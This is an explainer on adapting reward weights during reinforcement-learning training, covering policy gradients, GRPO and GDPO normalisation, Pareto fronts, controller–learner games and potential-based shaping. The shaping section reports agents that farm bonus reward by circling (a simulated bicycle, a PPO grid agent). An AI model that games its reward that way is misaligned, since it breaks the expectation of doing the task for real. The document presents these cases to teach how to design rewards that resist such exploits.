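# Adapting reward weights during reinforcement learning: when an outer controller helps and when it destabilises training

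## How the learner, the reward weights and the controller fit together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, often in simulation first, and to refine language models. These tasks usually have several goals. A walking robot should move fast, stay upright and limit wear on its motors, and a language model should answer correctly, in the right format and at a reasonable length. Engineers usually give each goal its own reward, multiply each reward by a number called its weight, and add up the results.

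Good weights are hard to guess, so some researchers use a second procedure that measures how well the program is doing during training and adjusts the weights. Training then consists of two nested loops. The outer loop changes the rewards the program learns from, which affects the performance that the outer loop measures next.

### A hopping robot with three rewards

*Hopper*, a standard test problem from the Gymnasium library of simulated tasks, simulates a two-dimensional, one-legged robot with a torso, thigh, leg and foot. Every 0.008 seconds, the simulator outputs the robot's *state*, eleven numbers giving the torso's height, four angles and six velocities. The program responds with an *action*, which here is three torques between −1 and 1, one per joint. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. In the methods below, the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for all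 its adjustable parameters. The network outputs probabilities, so the same state can lead to different actions. An *episode* lasts up to 1,000 steps, but ends early if the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or leans by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

At each step the robot earns 1 for still being upright, earns its forward speed $v_t$, and pays for effort, measured as the sum of its squared torques. These separate amounts form the *reward vector*:

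$$r_t = (1,\; v_t,\; -\lVert a_t\rVert^2)$$

The *reward weights* $w$ are the numbers that multiply the reward's parts, and the *weighted reward* is the resulting sum. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) present MORSE, a method that adjusts such weights automatically. They list default weights of 1 for survival, 1 for speed and 0.002 for effort. (Gymnasium's own default for effort is 0.001.) With MORSE's defaults, the weighted reward is $1 + v_t - 0.002\lVert a_t\rVert^2$. The *return* is the sum of the weighted reward over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

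With these weights, effort barely affects the total reward. The penalty for full torque on all three joints is 0.006 per step, while a robot hopping at 2 metres per second receives 3. If the effort weight were 2 instead of 0.002, the penalty would be 6 per step, and the same hop at full torque would have a negative total reward. The best policy is quite different in the two cases, even though the physics and the reward vector are identical.

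A reward can have its own weight only if the simulator returns it separately. MO-Gymnasium's *mo hopper*, a multi-objective version of the same robot, returns separate values for forward movement, jumping height and effort. Weights of 1, 0 and 0.001 recover the original single reward. That reward includes the survival bonus, so the bonus must be contained in one of the three values and can't be weighted independently.

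The designer's goal may differ from the weighted reward. Xie and colleagues shorten Hopper episodes to 100 steps and count an episode as a success only if the robot survives to the end, finishes beyond position 0.8 and stays within an effort limit at every step. The share of successful episodes is a *task metric*, a measure of that goal. Exceeding the effort limit on one step would fail the whole episode but lower the weighted reward by at most 0.006. If success is judged by the task metric, the three step-by-step rewards are *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards that guide learning and have no value of their own.

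### The policy gradient

The *learner* is the training algorithm together with the policy it trains. Policy-gradient learners estimate in which direction to move θ so that the expected return rises, and take a small step that way. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the direction as follows. Write τ for one complete episode, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the current policy and $R(\tau)$ for its return. The expected return is

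$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Nobody can sum over all possible episodes. But the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, and this turns the gradient into an average over episodes that the policy itself produces. The logarithm of $p_\theta(\tau)$ splits into a term for the starting state, terms for the physics and terms for the policy's choices. Only the last group depends on θ, which leaves

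$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In practice the learner runs some episodes and makes every action in them more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. This is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced along with a proof that its average update points in a direction of rising expected reward.

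REINFORCE is noisy, because it credits every action with the whole episode's return. Most current methods replace the return with the *advantage*: how much better an action did than the policy's average from the same state. Many estimate that average with a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict future reward. Two successors of REINFORCE account for much of current practice:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reuses each batch of episodes for several updates and clips the objective, so that the learner gains nothing by moving an action's probability more than, say, 20% from its old value.
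- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic: it samples a group of answers to the same question and takes each answer's reward, minus the group's mean and divided by the group's standard deviation, as its advantage.

GRPO comes from language-model training, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward is often given only once, for the finished answer.

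### Changing the weights turns the gradient

The return under weights $w$ is a sum, $R_w(\tau) = \sum_i w_i R_i(\tau)$, where $R_i$ is the return from the i-th reward alone. The weights do not depend on θ, so they pass straight through the derivative:

$$\nabla J_w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \nabla J_i(\theta)$$

The gradient of the weighted reward is the weighted sum of the gradients of its parts. For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient for survival is (−1, 2), the gradient for speed is (3, 1), and effort is negligible. With both weights at 1, the learner moves along (2, 3). Doubling the survival weight changes the direction to (1, 5). Raising it to 4 gives (−1, 9), so the first parameter now moves the opposite way. Each change takes effect at the next update, before the robot has learned anything new. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes only the length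 of the step, much as changing the learning rate would, because the direction depends on the ratios between the weights.

The rule is exact for REINFORCE. Practical learners depart from it in a few places, and anyone who builds a controller should know where.

Schulman and colleagues point out that PPO's clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order around the old policy. With the advantages held fixed, the first update on each batch therefore follows the weighted sum. Later updates on the same batch may drift from it as clipping removes some terms.

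The critic causes a larger discrepancy because, after a weight change, it still predicts returns under the old weights. If the hopper's survival weight doubles from 1 to 2, each step yields 1 more reward than the critic's predictions account for. All actions, including clumsy ones, then look better than average unless the code re-centres the advantages in each batch. A critic with a separate output for each reward avoids most of this error, since the learner can combine the existing predictions using the new weights.

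GRPO departs furthest because it divides by the standard deviation of the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. When the other answer satisfies neither reward, an answer that satisfies both therefore gets no more credit than an answer that satisfies one. The division can also cancel a weight. If the answers in a group differ on only one reward, its weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so a controller that doubles the weight doesn't change that group's advantages.

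To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group and then applies the weights, so that each weight again scales its own share of the advantage. GDPO outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues also report that, even with better normalisation, the model often maximises an objective that is much easier than the rest, whatever the weights are, and that even large differences in weight may fail to redirect it. Linearity describes only the next step, and the result of training also depends on which rewards the policy is able to raise.

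### The closed loop

The *controller* is the procedure that changes the reward weights during training. Let $k$ count its interventions. Each round then has three lines:

$$\theta_{k+1} = L(\theta_k,\, w_k)$$
$$m_{k+1} = M(\theta_{k+1}) + \text{noise}$$
$$w_{k+1} = C(w_k,\, m_1, \dots, m_{k+1})$$

In the first line, the learner $L$ makes one or more policy-gradient updates under the current weights. The second line measures the new policy's performance, giving the *performance signal* $m$. In the third, the controller $C$ sets new weights from the old ones and the measurements so far. For the hopper, $m$ might be the success rate over 50 test episodes. This estimate is noisy, with a standard error of 7 percentage points when the true success rate is 50%. If the rate is low because the robot keeps falling, $C$ might raise the survival weight from 1 to 1.1, and the learner would resume training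 under the new weights.

Other literatures use different terms for the same structure. The learner is the *inner loop* and the controller the *outer loop* in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), which uses these terms for an algorithm and the procedure that learns it. In *Learning Heuristic Selection with Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2020), the inner program is a planning system. At each step the controller receives the planner's internal state and a reward, then picks the next parameter setting. Some papers call the controller a *meta-agent*, though many of these controllers do less than the name suggests. Most controllers that adapt within a run start afresh each time, whereas *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term in its title for methods that carry experience from one run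 to the next.

Whenever the controller changes the reward weights, it changes the learner's objective. This breaks Williams's assumption that the distribution of rewards for a given input and output stays the same over time. He made that assumption because otherwise the expected reward is not a fixed function of the parameters. Changing the weights also changes the *best response*, the policy the learner would reach if the current weights were held fixed for long enough.

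How much damage this does depends on the learner. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams of learners in which a language model rewrote the shaping weights during training. The rewards changed faster than the critic could adapt, and behaviour rewarded under one set of weights could be penalised under the next. The shaping rewards were only about 5% as large as the base reward, so their size does not explain the failure. *Dual-Force* (2025), which trains on a fixed store of recorded data, similarly reports that updating the critic only once for each change of reward can destabilise the whole procedure. To prevent this, it gives the critic and the policy a description of the current reward as an extra input.

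Stored data makes changing reward weights harder to handle, because a learner that keeps old experience may also keep rewards computed under the old weights. PPO and GRPO avoid this problem by collecting fresh episodes, and GRPO also has no critic that must adjust to the new weights. With both methods, the learner's best response still shifts as the weights change.

The controller's target also moves, because the measurement $m_{k+1}$ depends on θ, which depends on every earlier set of weights and on how long training has run. The same weights can therefore give a success rate of 20% in the first hour and 70% in the tenth. If success rises from 30% to 40% after the weights change, the cause may be the new weights or just the extra training. *Timescale separation* reduces this problem by changing the weights so slowly that the learner stays close to its best response to them. The measurements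 then reflect the current weights much more than the learner's history, but each one takes longer to obtain.

### Fixed, scheduled and reactive weights

Three arrangements go by similar names, and only one of them forms a closed loop.

A *fixed shaping reward* adds guidance with a weight that never changes. Some forms are guaranteed not to favour one policy over another. One such form adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where Φ is a function that scores states, for instance by closeness to a goal. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only a contribution from the start and end. If Φ changes partway through an episode, each change leaves a term that does not cancel. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation* identifies these leftover terms as a bias that can pull the policy away from the optimum of the original task.

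A *schedule* changes the weights according to a plan made before the run, such as raising the hopper's effort weight from 0 to 0.002 over the first half of training. The learner's reward still changes, but the measurements do not affect the weights. Adriaensen and colleagues class both schedules and feedback rules as "dynamic", as opposed to "static" settings, which stay constant during a run. For reward weights, it is useful to separate the two, which can be done by repeating the run with a different random seed. A schedule produces the same sequence of weights again, whereas a *reactive* controller generally does not, because its weights depend on what the learner did.

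The original PPO paper includes an early reactive rule as an alternative to clipping. The training objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving the policy too far in one update. After each update, the rule halves β if the policy moved less than the target distance divided by 1.5, and doubles β if it moved more than 1.5 times the target. Schulman and colleagues compared this rule with constant values of β on seven simulated robot tasks, including Hopper, with three seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the adaptive rule scored between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on its target, and constant weights scored between 0.62 and 0.72. Clipping did better than either, scoring 0.82 in its best setting.

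The best adaptive setting beat the best constant one by only 0.02, with 21 runs each, which is weak evidence that adapting β improves results. The clearer benefit was convenience, as the rule soon corrected the starting value of β, so the choice of that value hardly mattered. β is also easier to adapt than reward weights, because changing it affects how far the policy moves within a single update, whereas a robot's success rate may take many updates to respond to a change in its reward weights.

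*JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a compact language model to judge answers, applies feedback to the reward weights themselves. It compares the batch average of each of four rewards with a target and adjusts the weights in proportion to the gap, putting more emphasis on rewards that lag and less on those near their targets. In its own comparison, adaptive weights outperformed fixed ones. The controller updates the weights only once every several training steps, to balance responding quickly with giving the policy time to learn from the current weights.

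## Deciding whether the weights should change during training

*JudgePanel*'s adaptive weights outperformed its fixed ones, but better fixed weights might have done just as well. Researchers usually give one of three reasons for changing the weights during training: they don't know the right ones, they expect a learner with limited time to learn faster from a reward other than the true one, or their goal includes a limit or another target that no fixed weights can express.

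### Searching for unknown weights

An engineer who doesn't know the right weights can search for them between training runs as well as during one. In a *sweep*, the engineer trains one learner for each of several fixed weightings and keeps the one that scores best on the task metric. Hopper has three rewards, which leaves two ratios to choose, so trying every combination of five values for each ratio takes 25 runs.

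A controller can try many weightings within a single run, but its measurements also reflect the extra training the learner receives along the way, and weights that suit a half-trained learner may not suit a new one. Once the controller has found good weights, the search for them is no longer a reason to keep changing them. An engineer can test whether the learner needed the weights to change by training a new learner from scratch on the controller's final weights. If the new learner does as well, the controller was useful for finding the weights, but they did not need to change during training.

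### The optimal reward problem

A designer may get better results by training a learner on something other than the designer's own goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an optimisation problem. Let $h$ be everything that happens in a learner's lifetime, including the time it spends learning, and let $F(h)$ be the designer's score for it. The *optimal reward* is

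$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where $A(r)$ is the learner when it trains on reward $r$, $E$ is an environment drawn at random, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration. If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the true reward, the optimal reward can't score worse on average.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions on a learner that foraged on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. Closed boxes held food, which escaped unless the learner ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime. The designer scored each reward function by how many meals the learner ate. The best one gave a penalty of 0.05 for each step the learner was hungry, reduced to 0.01 while a box was half open. The learner therefore practised opening empty boxes and already knew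 how to open them when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made it keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it then spent too little time eating.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured the effect with a two-part reward vector. Their learner looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only after reaching its square. One component rewarded eating, and the other rewarded actions that the learner had not recently taken in its current position.

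| Learner | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Trained on the best weights found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Able to track where the worm might be | – | – | 0.1153 |

The learner trained on the true reward ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a learner acting at random. In a companion experiment, the learner could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The best reward helped at intermediate planning depths by compensating for the learner's limits, and the benefit disappeared once the learner could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm.

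These learners planned with a model of their environment or used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) argues that for policy-gradient learners too, limited memory, network capacity, computation or data can justify a reward that changes which policy is optimal. Rewards with the same optimal policy can still differ in how fast an agent learns it. In the experiments in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), agents learned faster with a penalty for every step than with a reward for reaching the goal.

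All of this supports choosing a different reward, but not necessarily changing it during training. Singh and colleagues and Sorg and colleagues kept their weights constant throughout each lifetime. In the box experiment, one fixed reward served both the half of the lifetime without food and the half with it. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) later adapted the reward during the learner's lifetime in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, so that the search for a reward could use the learner's experience.

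Changing the reward during training has an advantage over keeping it fixed only if the learner's needs change. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the designer adapts the reward to the learner's current policy. The policy starts by choosing uniformly among all actions. The designer penalises one bad action and rewards the rest equally, so the learner drops that action. The designer then adds a penalty for another bad action, and repeats this until only the best action is left. But this learner always switches straight to the actions with the highest reward, so a fixed reward for only the best action would have needed just one update. Changing the reward in steps could help a learner that cannot use the final reward at the start. For instance, a hopping robot that keeps falling over may gain little from a reward for speed. If the designer can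 predict when the learner will be ready for the final reward, a schedule is enough.

### Can fixed weights reach the whole Pareto front?

The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which improving one objective must make another worse. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) justifies adapting the weights of language-model rewards partly by the common argument that fixed weights provably miss any part of the front that curves inwards. But the front has no such parts in a finite decision problem with randomised policies.

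The proof uses the share of time $d(s,a)$ that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. As Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, set out, the average of the i-th reward is linear in these shares:

$$J_i = \sum_{s,a} r_i(s,a)\, d(s,a)$$

The possible shares must also satisfy linear equations, because the time spent in each state must match the rate at which the policy enters it. The possible shares therefore form a *polytope*, a convex shape with flat faces, and so do the possible reward averages. If $d$ is any mixture of two policies' shares, a single policy can achieve it by choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$.

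Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that every point on the Pareto front maximises the weighted reward for some set of non-negative weights. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the achievable set was irregular.

A problem with one state and three actions shows which part of the argument still holds. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the smaller of two totals.

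| Policy | First total | Second total | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A or B, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the policy must be deterministic, C is on the Pareto front and is the best choice, but no fixed weights lead to it. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, A is worth $w$, B is worth $1-w$ and C is worth 0.4, and either A or B is always worth at least 0.5. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that fixed weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies in this way when policies must be deterministic. If the policy may randomise, the equal mixture of A and B beats C on both totals, so C is no longer on the front.

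With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of the two have a weighted reward of 0.5, so this reward does not favour the equal mixture. With any other weights, the learner chooses only A or only B.

A limit causes the same problem. Suppose the goal is to maximise the first total while keeping the second at 0.3 or more. The best policy chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%. Unequal weights lead to always choosing A, which violates the limit, or always choosing B, which earns nothing on the first total. Mixed optima are common. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when every improvement in an objective counts towards the goal, a mixture of deterministic policies achieves the best outcome, and the mixture needs no more policies than there are objectives.

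This difficulty comes from the flat faces of the polytope. With continuous actions the front can be curved, and fixed weights can then select a single point on it. Suppose moving at speed $v$ costs effort $v^2$. The weighted reward $v - wv^2$ is highest at $v = 1/(2w)$, so a designer who wants effort to stay at or below 1 can set $w = 0.5$. A small error in $w$ causes only a small error in speed. The designer has to find this weight but doesn't need to change it afterwards.

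### What this means for neural policies

The convexity result covers all randomised policies, but a given neural network can represent only some of them. Policies for simulated robots often output a mean and a spread for each torque. Such a policy cannot easily choose at random between a careful gait and a fast one, and torques halfway between the two may make the robot fall. The front for this restricted class can curve inwards, so fixed weights may miss parts of it. Language models can mix behaviours more easily because each token depends on the text before it, so a random choice among the first few tokens can commit the model to a short answer or a long one.

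Training may also stop before reaching the Pareto front. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore aim for *Pareto-stationary* policies, at which no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. If a learner is stuck where the gradient of one weighted sum is zero, different weights may give a nonzero gradient that moves it. Being stuck is a legitimate reason to change the weights, but only training runs can establish whether it applies, and a different random seed might help as much.

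Lu, Herman and Yu give two practical reasons why training with fixed weights finds so few of the policies on the front. Most algorithms favour deterministic policies, and a tiny error in the weights is enough to turn a stochastic optimum into a deterministic one. Their solution is to keep the weights fixed and add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward, which makes the best policy unique. One such function is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices.

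In the three-action problem, suppose the weights are equal and the learner also receives 0.05 times the policy's entropy. The best policy then chooses A and B with probability 0.468 each and C with probability 0.063, and both totals are 0.494. If the weights are slightly off, at 0.51 and 0.49, the smaller total is 0.401, compared with 0 without the entropy term. On several simulated robot tasks, Lu, Herman and Yu's algorithm achieved state-of-the-art results, which varied much less between random seeds than those of other algorithms that use weighted sums.

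### A game between the controller and the learner

Non-linear goals provide the best theoretical case for moving weights. The smaller of two totals equals the lowest weighted average of them, because that average puts all its weight on the smaller one. The designer's goal in the three-action problem is therefore

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{0 \le w \le 1}\; \big[\,w J_1(\pi) + (1-w) J_2(\pi)\,\big]$$

This is a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a policy $\pi$ to raise the weighted reward and the controller chooses weights to lower it. The value is the same whichever side moves first. If the controller moves first, the learner earns the larger of $w$ and $1-w$, so the controller sets equal weights to hold the reward to 0.5. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best attainable weighted reward is always convex and piecewise linear in the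 weights, which makes finding the worst-case weights a convex problem. Solving that problem does not yield the policy, though. In this example the solution is equal weights, and under those weights A and B earn the learner the same reward.

Playing the game repeatedly avoids this problem. Suppose the controller starts at $w = 0.6$ and, after each round, moves 0.2 of weight to whichever of that round's totals was smaller. The learner responds with A and earns (1, 0). The controller then lowers $w$ to 0.4, the learner responds with B and earns (0, 1), and $w$ returns to 0.6. After any even number of rounds, the totals average (0.5, 0.5), which is the best possible outcome.

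Zahavy and colleagues extend this to any goal that is a convex function $f$ of the time shares $d$, with lower values being better. In one version, the controller averages the shares over all policies so far and sets the next reward to minus the gradient of $f$ at that average. Actions that would improve the goal most then earn the most. The guarantee depends on each side's *regret*, the amount by which its choices did worse on average than the best single choice in hindsight. After $K$ rounds,

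$$f(\bar d_K) - f^{\text{opt}} \;\le\; \epsilon_K + \delta_K$$

where $\bar d_K$ is the average of the shares and $\epsilon_K$ and $\delta_K$ are the two regrets. With suitable algorithms on both sides, the total error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

The learner doesn't have to reach its best response in every round. Zahavy and colleagues show that one update per round is enough for UCRL2, an algorithm for finite problems, and point to a similar bound for MDPO, a close relative of common policy-gradient methods. They conjecture that other reinforcement learners can also be adapted to changing rewards.

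Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use the same game to bring a vector of measurements into a target set, such as "hits a rock in at most 20% of episodes". The controller sets the reward, the learner trains on it, and the controller adjusts the reward according to the new policy's measurements. After $T$ rounds, the distance from the target set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

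$$\Big(\tfrac{B}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon_1\Big)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \epsilon_0 + 2\epsilon_1$$

where $B$ bounds the size of each step's measurements, $\epsilon_0$ is the learner's shortfall from its best response and $\epsilon_1$ is the measurement error. More rounds shrink only the first term, so a controller can't make up for a learner that trains badly or a metric that is too noisy.

The bound is also pessimistic. Its first term falls to about 1% of the largest possible total only after 10,000 rounds, yet Miryoosefi and colleagues' game method satisfied its limits on a small grid world after roughly 8,000 environment steps in total. A rival method that adapts Lagrange multipliers (weights that rise while a limit is exceeded) needed about as many steps. Unlike the rival, the game method could also enforce a limit on how unevenly the robot visited the grid.

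### The average policy and the last policy

These guarantees apply to the average over all rounds, and the last policy can be much worse. In the three-action example, every policy the learner produces is pure, so the smaller total is 0 in every round and saving the best checkpoint doesn't help. Always choosing C would have scored 0.4. If both sides make very small updates instead, the weights and the policy circle the balanced point without settling on it.

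Miryoosefi and colleagues obtain the average by picking one of the saved policies at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. Their networks had 8,704 parameters, so storing many copies took little space, but language models have billions of parameters and would need far more. In a small finite problem, the designer can average the time shares and convert the result into one policy, but averaging the parameters of neural networks does not produce an equivalent policy.

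The average may also not be what the designer wants. A hopper that runs in half its episodes and stands safely still in the other half can have good average speed and safety without ever running safely. For tasks like this, the designer should define success for each episode, as Xie and colleagues do for Hopper. The success rate is then an ordinary average, and a fixed reward of 1 for each successful episode expresses it exactly. The game argument is then no reason to change the weights. Shaping rewards are used because success is rare at first, so they have to be justified by faster learning.

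### When a fixed weighting or a small sweep is better

Fixed weights are the natural choice when the designer can say how much of one reward is worth a given amount of another, or can score each episode directly. They also have the advantage when the designer must deploy a single policy, since the learner then trains towards one objective and its last policy is the one that matters. If small changes in the weights make that policy jump between extremes, an entropy term is a simpler remedy to try than a controller.

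A small sweep works well when there are few ratios to choose, runs take little compute and a broad range of weights performs well. Sorg, Singh and Lewis found such a range in two further foraging tasks with three rewards. The best weights were (0.267, −0.963, 0.047) in the first task and (0.219, −0.975, 0.048) in the second, which gave 0.0895 and 0.0806 worms per step. Rounding the weights to (0.25, −1, 0.05) gave 0.0896 and 0.0801, while the true reward alone gave 0.0138 and 0.0335. Roughly correct weights, which a coarse grid can find, therefore gave almost all the gain. Both tasks were tiny, so an engineer with a larger problem should first check how sharply the task metric changes between neighbouring weightings.

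A controller is easier to justify when the goal includes a limit and the weight needed to meet it changes as the learner improves, or when a single run takes so much compute that even a coarse sweep is impractical.

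## Limiting what the controller may change

Raising the weight on a shaping reward can help a learner, but if the weight is too high, the learner may get more reward from shaping than from doing the task. A designer can guard against this by bounding the weights or by using a form of shaping reward that doesn't change the best policy at any weight.

### A bicycle that earns more by circling

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step to the right. A step right now gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so riding one square forward and one back gives a total of 1. With no time limit, the bicycle can repeat this forever and collect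 more reward than it would on any route to the goal.

The problem appears only above a certain weight. If the bonus is $b$, a trip forward and back earns $b - 2$. With a bonus of 1.5, circling loses reward and the best policy is to ride to the goal, but with a bonus of 2.5 the best policy is to circle. A controller that kept raising the bonus because the bicycle was slow to arrive would cross this threshold, and the crossing would not be detectable from the weights alone.

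Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but not punished it for driving away.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports a similar failure with PPO. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only gap in a wall or in a line of lava, and received a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank. Moving to a neighbouring square and back takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating this loop forever is worth about $0.118/(1-0.99^6) \approx 2.0$, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

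### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is the guaranteed form of shaping reward introduced earlier, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999 in the paper that Klassen's lecture slides explain. It uses the score Φ of each state, called the state's *potential*:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. If the bicycle's four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step left now incurs a penalty of 3. A trip forward and back costs 2, exactly as it did without shaping.

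The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state between the first and the last contributes $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when the agent arrives and $-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the end term is zero, shaping changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can influence. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including among those a particular neural network can represent. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of shaping guarantees this without further knowledge of the environment.

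The end term matters because a policy can influence where an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the learner prefers the first state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is 0.

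Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. However, the potential should keep its usual value at a time limit in PPO code that adds the critic's prediction of the reward that would have followed. An accurate critic trained on the shaped reward predicts $V(s_T)-\Phi(s_T)$, where $V$ is the expected return without shaping, and the $-\Phi(s_T)$ already cancels the end term.

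*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of the zero rule. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper's method gives up the guarantee to try to speed up learning. In GRPO with one total reward per answer, a potential has no effect, because it adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt, and subtracting the group's mean removes that constant.

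Potential-based shaping can't replace a reward that the designer wants for its own sake. For example, the hopper's speed reward is almost a potential-based reward already, because the speeds add up to the distance between start and finish. But setting the final potential to zero would cancel the reward for that distance on the last step.

### Changing the weight on a potential

A potential multiplied by a weight $w$ is another potential. If the weight stays constant within each episode, shaping changes the return by $-w\Phi(s_0)$, and the ranking of policies is the same for every $w$. A controller can therefore double the weight between episodes, or make it negative, without changing the best policy.

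PPO makes it easy to break this condition by accident. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, each copy of the environment runs for 128 steps between updates, while an episode can last 324. A controller that acted after every update would often change the weight in the middle of an episode. The simplest solution is for each episode to keep the weight it started with.

If the weight has to change within an episode, Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, show that the shaping reward must use the new weight for the next state and the old weight for the current one:

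$$F_t = \gamma\, w_{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - w_t\Phi(s_t)$$

The sum again reduces to a constant, $-w_0\Phi(s_0)$, if the final potential is zero. Code that simply multiplies the whole shaping reward by the current weight $w_t$ gives a different total:

$$-w_0\Phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(w_{t-1}-w_t)\,\Phi(s_t)$$

Each change of weight adds an amount to the total shaping reward, equal to the old weight minus the new one, times the potential at that moment. If the weight falls from 1 to 0 while the bicycle is on the square with potential 9, the bicycle keeps a bonus of 9 that it would otherwise have lost later. In the worst case, the weight is 1 for every step right and 0 for every step left, which recreates the original circling reward. State-dependent weights, such as those in BiPaRS, cause the same problem if they multiply the whole shaping reward.

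Devlin and Kudenko tested their form with a Q-learning agent in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the state received a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the shaping reward never settled. The agent still learned the shortest route in 1,000 episodes, though more slowly than an agent without shaping.

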